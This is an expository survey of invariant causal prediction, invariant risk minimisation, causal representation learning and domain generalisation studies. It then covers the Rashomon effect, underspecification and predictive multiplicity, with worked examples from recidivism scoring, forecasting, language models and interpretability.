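Researchers can't assign bullying at random, but schools, hospitals and years differ in ways nobody planned. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) use such differences to look for causes. They assume that the relation between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same when other things change. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, tests every set of predictors and keeps those whose relation to the outcome is the same in all environments. With high probability, the true set of causes is among those kept, so a predictor that belongs to all of them is probably a cause.

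Suppose game time X causes aggression Y, which causes detentions Z. In two schools, A and B, Y equals X plus an independent noise term with variance 1, and Z equals Y plus a second independent noise term. X has variance 1 in school A and 3 in school B. Teachers give detentions more erratically in school B, so the second noise term has variance 2 in school A and 16 in school B. All the averages are zero.

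| Predictors used | Best prediction of Y in school A | Best prediction of Y in school B | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, error variance 2 | 0, error variance 4 | No |
| Games | X, error variance 1 | X, error variance 1 | Yes |
| Detentions | 0.5Z | 0.2Z | No |
| Both | 0.67X + 0.33Z | 0.94X + 0.06Z | No |

Only the set containing games alone survives, so the method correctly reports games as a cause. If the schools differed only in how they gave detentions, aggression would have the same distribution in both, and the empty set would survive too. No predictor belongs to the empty set, so the method would report no causes. The method therefore needs environments that change the causes. It also needs the outcome's mechanism to stay the same across environments, and closer playground supervision at one school would change that mechanism.

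### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction starts from a list of possible causes, but a picture consists only of pixels. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which also learns the features from the data. IRM seeks the representation and classifier with the lowest average error over the training environments, provided that no other classifier using the same representation does better in any of them. Suppose most pictures of cows show grass, but the share differs between countries. The best weight to put on grass then also differs, so the condition should make IRM ignore grass.

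Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail even with unlimited data from every environment. In their model, each feature equals the label (+1 or −1) times some strength, plus Gaussian noise. Stable features have the same strength in every environment, while the strengths of misleading features vary. When the learner observes a linear mixture of the features, IRM finds the best predictor based on stable features alone if there are more environments than misleading features. Otherwise, it generally prefers a predictor that also uses misleading features.

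The failure is easy to reproduce with two environments and two misleading features whose noise has the same variance everywhere. Suppose the features' strengths are 1 and 3 in one environment and 3 and 1 in the other. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has strength 4 in both. A predictor that uses the sum satisfies IRM's condition and makes fewer training errors than one that ignores it. In a new environment with strengths −3 and −1, the sum has strength −4 and points to the wrong label. A third training environment with strengths 1 and 1 would have ruled out the sum, which has strength 2 there, and no other combination of the two features is stable in all three.

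The problem is worse for nonlinear mixtures, for which Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only stable features on nearly all the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained one elsewhere. This predictor almost satisfies the practical version of IRM, which replaces the strict condition with a penalty. Yet it can be wrong about 97% of the time in a new environment if the misleading correlations reverse strongly enough there. The construction proves that IRM's criterion does not rule out such a predictor, but not that training would find it. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath, Tangella and colleagues found that the practical version can also miss the right invariance on very simple problems and then do worse than ordinary training.

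### Recovering hidden causes

*Causal representation learning* has the more ambitious aim of recovering the hidden variables behind recordings such as pictures, together with the causal graph that connects them. If the graph has no arrows, the task is to separate independent sources, which is already impossible for general nonlinear mixing without further information. Researchers therefore use interventions on the hidden variables, or environments in which the variables' mechanisms differ. According to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), Buchholz and colleagues proved in 2023 that interventions on single hidden variables can be enough under general nonlinear mixing, even if nobody knows which variable each intervention affects. They assumed that the hidden variables influence one another linearly, with Gaussian noise.

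Ng and colleagues allow environments that change several mechanisms at once, in unknown ways and without removing any arrows from the causal graph. The mixing can be any smooth, reversible function, and each hidden variable is a nonlinear function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. In their proof, a variable z that influences no other hidden variable appears in the log-density only in the term −(z − f)²/2σ², where f depends on the causes of z and σ² is the variance of its noise. This term has constant curvature in z, whereas a variable with effects generally adds terms whose curvature varies. One can therefore find a variable without effects, remove it, and repeat until the whole graph is known.

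Some ambiguity remains about the variables. In a chain A → B → C, the method recovers A and B up to a separate transformation of each, but its estimate of C may also contain some of B. The environments must also differ in enough ways. For this chain, one of the conditions alone requires nine environments.

Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, need far fewer environments, but they assume linear influences and linear mixing without measurement noise. Each of their interventions holds several unknown variables constant. A constant variable adds no variation to the recordings, so researchers can work out which variables each environment holds constant by comparing the directions in which the recordings vary. For any two hidden variables, some environment must hold the first constant but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Twelve environments can meet this condition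 for 924 hidden variables if each variable is constant in a different set of six. If each intervention targets a single variable, the number of environments must grow in proportion to the number of variables.

The method also needs passive data at two noise levels, and the ratio between the levels must differ for each variable. Unlike most work in this field, the paper gives guarantees for finite samples. The error in the estimated mixing shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n observations.

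Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three earlier methods on a real device whose hidden variables they controlled. A lamp with adjustable red, green and blue light shone through two rotating polarisers into a camera. An ordinary network trained on pictures labelled with the true settings could recover all five settings, so the pictures contained enough information to determine them.

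None of the three methods recovered the settings consistently. The method of Buchholz and colleagues received 60,000 pictures from environments that matched its assumptions about the hidden variables. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.285 with the true settings, compared with 0.891 on simulated pictures without noise, so noise in the real pictures seems to be the main cause of its failure. Another method found the colours but not the polarisers' angles, even though it also received direct measurements of the angles. The remaining method failed on both real and simulated data, for reasons the researchers could not determine. They point out that a method that fails such a simple test will probably fail on harder problems too, although passing it would not guarantee success elsewhere.

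### Whether causal methods predict better in new environments

Ordinary training pools the data from all environments and minimises the average error. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared ordinary training with methods designed for new environments, including IRM, on image datasets. They found that none of these methods was systematically better than ordinary training. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the comparison showed that earlier reports of progress had come largely from inconsistent testing.

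In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether it helps to use only causes as predictors. They studied 16 tasks, such as predicting income or a diagnosis of diabetes, and used published research to sort the features by their causal relation to the outcome. For diabetes, they counted education and former smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. In every task, models that used all the features were more accurate in new environments than models that used only causes. Adding effects to the causes also improved the predictions. IRM and related methods did no better than standard models trained on the causal features.

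Nastl and Hardt do not think this contradicts the theory. A model that uses all the direct causes has the best guarantee against arbitrarily large changes in the features, but real changes may be mild enough for other features to remain useful. For example, if both schools gave detentions in the same way, a model that used both games and detentions would work equally well in each school, and better than one that used games alone.

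Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examined three of the tasks and found that many features classed as causal were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most, while for many others it hardly changed. They suspect that the classification was wrong or that there were hidden common causes. In their simulation, the causal model performed better than the alternative when the relation between the other features and the outcome reversed, and worse when that relation stayed the same.

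The tests may also be too easy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, observed that on most standard tests, models that are more accurate in familiar environments are also more accurate in new ones. They argue that this would not happen if the tests included harmful changes in misleading correlations. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* adds that averages can hide such changes, because the pattern does not hold in some groups of test cases. Ordinary training's good record is therefore weak evidence of how well it works in environments where a misleading correlation reverses.

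A few labelled cases from the new environment can help choose between stable models. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study this for linear models in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* Each model is trained on plentiful data from an old environment and uses a different set of predictors that might be stable. If one model is nearly right in the new environment and the others are clearly worse, the number of labelled cases needed can fall from about d/ε to about d, where d is the number of features and ε is the acceptable excess error. Ignoring constant factors, with 50 features and an ε of 0.01, the number falls from about 5,000 to about 50.

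A learner needs roughly 1/Δ labelled cases to choose between two models whose squared errors differ by Δ, or about 100 cases for a difference of 0.01 and 10,000 for a difference of 0.0001. With far fewer cases, no algorithm can reliably match the better model, even with unlimited data from the old environment.

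## How much equally accurate models disagree in practice

Engineers often have no labelled cases from the environment where they will use a model, so they pick the model most accurate on held-out cases from the training distribution. Many other models may score almost as well. How much the choice matters depends on how differently these models behave.

### Equal accuracy, different predictions

Suppose a hospital has two programs that predict whether a patient has a certain disease, and each is correct for 90 of the same 100 patients. If both are wrong for the same ten, they agree on every patient. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 20, and the diagnosis of each of those 20 depends on which program the hospital uses.

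In 2001 the American statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the *Rashomon effect*. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. The *Rashomon set* of a model class H contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin ε of the best:

{h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε},

where L(h) is the error of model h and h* is the model with the lowest error. If the best model is wrong about 10% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong about at most 11%.

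*Predictive multiplicity* is disagreement among equally accurate models about individual cases. It can be measured by how often two models picked at random disagree, or by *ambiguity*, the share of cases on which at least two models in the set disagree. The two measures can differ widely. If each of 100 models gets only one of 100 cases wrong, and no two models get the same case wrong, any two models disagree on only 2% of the cases, but the ambiguity is 100%.

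In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) distinguish predictive multiplicity, which concerns cases like those in training, from *underspecification*, in which models equally accurate on such cases differ in some other respect, such as their accuracy on data from a new source.

### Changing only the random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) provided the first broad evidence of underspecification in practical systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They introduce the problem with a simulated epidemic. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, each infected person infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average, so the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately, just as points on the two-slope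 line determine only the sum of m₁ and m₂.

For example, the growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2 days. The two epidemics look the same until the disease starts to run out of people to infect. In the model, about 30% of the population has the disease at the peak of the first epidemic, and less than 5% at the peak of the second. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, fits that matched the early counts equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Which fit the program returned depended on the starting value of D in its search. Later counts would show which fit was right, but by then the forecast would be of little use. Epidemiologists instead use other evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

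Nobody can write down the tied models in this way for a large neural network, so the researchers trained the same network many times on the same data, changing little except the random seed. They checked that the resulting models were about equally accurate on held-out cases, then gave them *stress tests*, which measure behaviour that the usual test does not cover. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million pictures, and repeated only the last stage of its training 30 times. The table shows each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

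| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies differed up to about twenty times as much on the altered pictures as on ordinary ones, and their accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly predicted which would do better on the altered ones. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of ordinary pictures and 51% of pictures with unusual settings. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%.

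The study found similar effects in language and medicine. The researchers trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then made 20 versions of each copy by training it further to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were right in 96.0% to 96.5% of ordinary cases. For the stress test, the researchers used sentences in which the wording settles the answer but a model could also rely on stereotypes about professions. They measured how closely each model's preferences followed the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models.

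In the medical case, 15 networks predicted acute kidney injury from the hospital records of about 700,000 patients. There were three network designs, each trained with five random seeds. All 15 networks scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the study's measure of accuracy. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more. Two networks that differed only in their seed each changed many decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

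Simple models have the problem too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predicted pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants occur in groups that are nearly always found together, so each model used a different variant from each group. The models were about equally accurate for British people, but their accuracy varied much more for people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the models' accuracy for British people and their accuracy for non-British people was only 0.135.

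### How this differs from a misleading feature

Some models fail in new settings because of a misleading feature in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a program that diagnosed skin cancer partly from the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information that was not in the picture, so the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use the ink. Retraining with a new seed would not help. Engineers can remove the fault only by accepting lower accuracy on pictures from that distribution or by collecting different data.

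Underspecification is different because at least one equally accurate model lacks the fault. Retrained models vary in how badly they fail, and engineers may be able to remove the fault without losing accuracy on cases like those in the training data. The pronoun models fit this description, since their accuracy was almost unrelated to how much they relied on stereotypes. In a preliminary test, a kidney model trained without any record of the time was also as accurate as one trained with it.

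The picture experiment is less clear. On heavily pixelated pictures, ResNet-50's average accuracy fell by 56 percentage points, while the standard deviation between seeds was only 2.4 points, so choosing the best seed would recover very little of the loss. But changing the seed explores only a small part of the Rashomon set, so other equally accurate models may not have this weakness. D'Amour and colleagues expect much more variety from changing other arbitrary choices, such as the training algorithm.

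### People leaving prison

More recent studies show that the amount of disagreement varies widely between tasks. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) describes a case in which equally accurate models mostly agreed. Prisons in Catalonia have used a program called RisCanvi since 2009 to help assess whether inmates will reoffend. Using records of about 17,500 releases, the researchers searched for simple scoring systems, which add up points for 43 features of a prisoner and compare the total with a threshold. They found 78 that had a training error within one percentage point of the best they found and treated different groups about equally well.

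Singh and Castillo tested these systems on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two systems picked at random made the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people. For the remaining people, more than 560, the prediction depended on which system the prison used.

The systems could have disagreed far more. Suppose that each of 78 models is wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of the ordinary scoring systems in the study, and that the errors are spread as evenly as possible. For each person, about 27 models are then wrong and 51 are right, so 27 × 51 = 1,377 of the 3,003 pairs of models disagree about that person, and average agreement is only about 54%. The systems in the study agreed much more because they tended to be wrong about the same people, and they disagreed mostly about people close to the threshold.

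The systems agreed even though the points they gave to each feature varied considerably. Singh and Castillo suggest that the extra requirements may have contributed to this agreement. Each system had to limit differences between groups, and none could lower a person's score for a factor that should raise the risk. The search may also have missed other qualifying systems, and adding them could only increase the number of people about whom at least two systems disagree.

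### Forecasts that move in opposite directions

Forecasts can disagree even when their errors are equal. Suppose the true value is 10 on two consecutive days. A forecast of 9 then 11 is off by 1 each day, and so is a forecast of 11 then 9, but the first predicts a rise and the second a fall.

Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, measured this kind of disagreement on 11 datasets, including exchange rates, weather and cash withdrawals. They trained 19 types of neural network, each with ten random seeds and several settings, and kept every model whose error was within 5% of the best. For each forecast, the two models that disagreed most about direction predicted opposite movements at 84% of the time steps, on average.

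That figure partly reflects the size of the sets, because among hundreds of models at least two will usually disagree. The average share of models that disagreed with the majority at each step, 20%, is a better guide to ordinary disagreement. But the majority was sometimes narrow. In one example, 75 of 173 models predicted that the price of Bitcoin would rise over the following week, and 98 predicted a fall. In another, 165 of 332 models predicted that electricity demand in Queensland would peak that evening, and 167 predicted a peak the next morning, a difference that would matter to a power company scheduling its generators.

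Albini and colleagues found that the average gap between two forecasts was only weakly related to whether the two moved in the same direction. Comparing forecasts by their average gap, as is usual, would therefore not have revealed these conflicts.

### Which kind of randomness matters

A seed usually controls several random choices at once. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, varied them separately. They trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in their starting values, only in the order of the training data, or only in *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In a further group, the networks differed in all three. They repeated this on three tabular datasets and two datasets of small images.

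On the tabular data, changing the starting values had the largest effect. The networks' accuracy varied more, so fewer came close to the best, but those that did generally disagreed more. Changing the data order or dropout produced more near-best networks, and they disagreed less. Changing all three gave results similar to changing the starting values alone. The number of near-best models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree.

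On the pictures, disagreement depended more on the task than on the source of randomness. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, were right about 86% of the time, but for up to about half of the test pictures, at least one near-best network gave a different answer from the others. With pictures of clothing, where accuracy was about 93%, this share was typically below 20%. These shares measure ambiguity, which counts a picture even if only one network differs, so two networks picked at random would disagree much less often.

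### Language models that part and come together

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that language models do not always become more alike as they learn. The study used the Pythia models, which other researchers had trained several times with different seeds and saved at many stages. For each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, it used KL divergence to compare five copies' predictions of the next token in a sample of 4,662 tokens.

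The copies went through four phases:

1. Until about step 16 of training, they gave every token nearly the same probability, and the differences between them hardly changed.
2. Until about step 256, they quickly became more alike as they learned how common each token is.
3. Until about step 2,000, they quickly grew apart as they began to use the surrounding text.
4. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again. The smallest did not, and ended about as far apart as they had started.

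The models' predictions kept improving throughout. Two models can both become more accurate while disagreeing more with each other, just as two students who each study a different half of a textbook can disagree more than they did before studying.

The copies also agreed more about common words and grammatical words such as "the" than about nouns, verbs and adjectives. Their predictions of rare tokens were further apart at the end of training than at the start. The trend with size is encouraging, but the largest model in the study is tiny by current standards, so the study does not show how closely today's models would agree. Models that make similar predictions can also have different representations, as the theorems on nearly equal predictions showed.

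### Several perfect explanations of one network

Models can give the same answer for a case while relying on different features. Apicella and colleagues compared networks that agreed and estimated which features each relied on most. In their tabular data, networks with different starting values shared fewer of these features than networks that differed only in data order or dropout.

The explanation may not be unique even for a single network. *Mechanistic interpretability* means working out which algorithm a trained network uses and which parts of the network carry it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the field's criteria. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check all the candidate explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is true when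 exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network with this layout and one output has 18 connections, so there are only 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which to keep.

Researchers look for such explanations in two main ways. The first is to find a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the same outputs as the whole, and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found many different circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they also found several ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, all consistent with the neurons' activity.

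The second way is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that correspond to its intermediate steps. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". To test a match, researchers change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the outputs still agree. In the XOR network, the outputs always agreed for both algorithms the researchers tried, and each algorithm matched several groups of neurons. These interventions therefore did not single out one explanation, even though interventions can distinguish causal graphs that passive data cannot.

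Some rival explanations may differ only in notation. Suppose a neuron is active when at least one of its two inputs, A and B, is true. If activity means "true", the neuron computes "A or B", and if activity means "false", it computes "neither A nor B". But explanations that attribute a behaviour to circuits with different neurons differ on how the network works. An engineer who disables one circuit to stop the behaviour may find that another still produces it.

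Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. If it only has to predict what a network will do or help people control it, several explanations can be acceptable. Those who think that understanding requires a single explanation need stricter criteria. A third option is to require each explanation to pass several kinds of test. Philosophers often accept more than one explanation of the same event, usually because the explanations answer different questions or describe the event at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues ruled this out by comparing only explanations with the same purpose and level of detail. It is uncertain how far their result applies to large networks, where nobody can check every candidate.

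### Stress tests and averaging

Teney and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, accuracy on familiar cases cannot identify the model that will do best on data from a new source. A stress test gives some of the missing information, but only about changes its designers thought of. D'Amour and colleagues found that good performance on one stress test usually did little to predict a model's performance on another.

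A test result also applies only to the particular trained model tested. On a test of social stereotypes, the scores of the five BERT copies spanned 3.35 points. The scores of the top six models on the test's public ranking spanned less than that, even though those models differed in size, design and training data. Comparing two designs therefore requires training each of them several times.

Averaging the predictions of many models, or letting them vote, removes much of the influence of the seed but not a fault that most of the models share. If 60% of retrained models follow a shortcut, a vote among a large number of them will almost always follow it too. D'Amour and colleagues therefore prefer to restrict the choice to models that meet the needs of the application, and average only those. With a small group, the seeds still have some influence, since two groups of three models may give different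 predictions for the same case. Singh and Castillo add that an average of many models is harder to explain to the person it affects.

### Passing doubtful cases to people

Disagreement can also help identify doubtful cases. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) studies a system that scores each case and sends those with low scores to a human expert. The score is high if the models' average prediction is far from an even split and small changes to the input hardly affect the individual models' predictions.

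In one experiment, 100 versions of BERT judged whether two sentences mean the same. When no cases were sent to experts, the models' average prediction was wrong about 17% of the time. Raising the score required to skip review cut the share of errors that escaped review almost to zero, but gave the experts more work. Banerjee and colleagues limited that work by capping the share of cases under review at the models' error rate plus 15 percentage points, or about 32% here. With this cap, uncaught errors made up around 5% of cases across all their datasets. The decisions of smaller groups, of up to 30 models, got closer to those of all 100 as the groups grew.

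The method assumes that the expert is always right, and it works only for errors with a low score. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that models can agree and all be wrong. This is most likely when the models share a shortcut, and the system then does not refer the case to the expert.

### Choosing for other reasons

If many models are equally accurate, engineers can choose one for its other merits while losing little or no accuracy. The simple scoring systems in the prison study, which staff can check by adding up the points, were almost as accurate as CatBoost, a much more complex method that an outside audit had recommended. Their *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy for people who reoffended and for those who did not, was 70.0%, compared with 70.7% for CatBoost.

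Singh and Castillo also used this freedom to look for fairer systems. Their search reduced the largest difference in error rates between groups, defined by age, sex and nationality, to 5 percentage points on the test data. With CatBoost, false-alarm rates alone differed by 11.4 points. The improvement over ordinary scoring systems was small on the test data, where the ordinary systems' false-alarm rates differed by 2.5 points and their rates of missed reoffenders by 5.9.

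When the 78 systems disagree about a person, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest score any of them gives, based on the legal principle of deciding in the defendant's favour when in doubt. Compared with an ordinary scoring system, this policy reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but increased the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Among the 1,881 people in the test, there were about 200 fewer false alarms and nearly 80 more missed reoffenders.

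The policy still requires an arbitrary choice about which systems count as accurate enough. Adding a system to the set can lower a person's score but never raise it, so a wider margin makes the policy more lenient.
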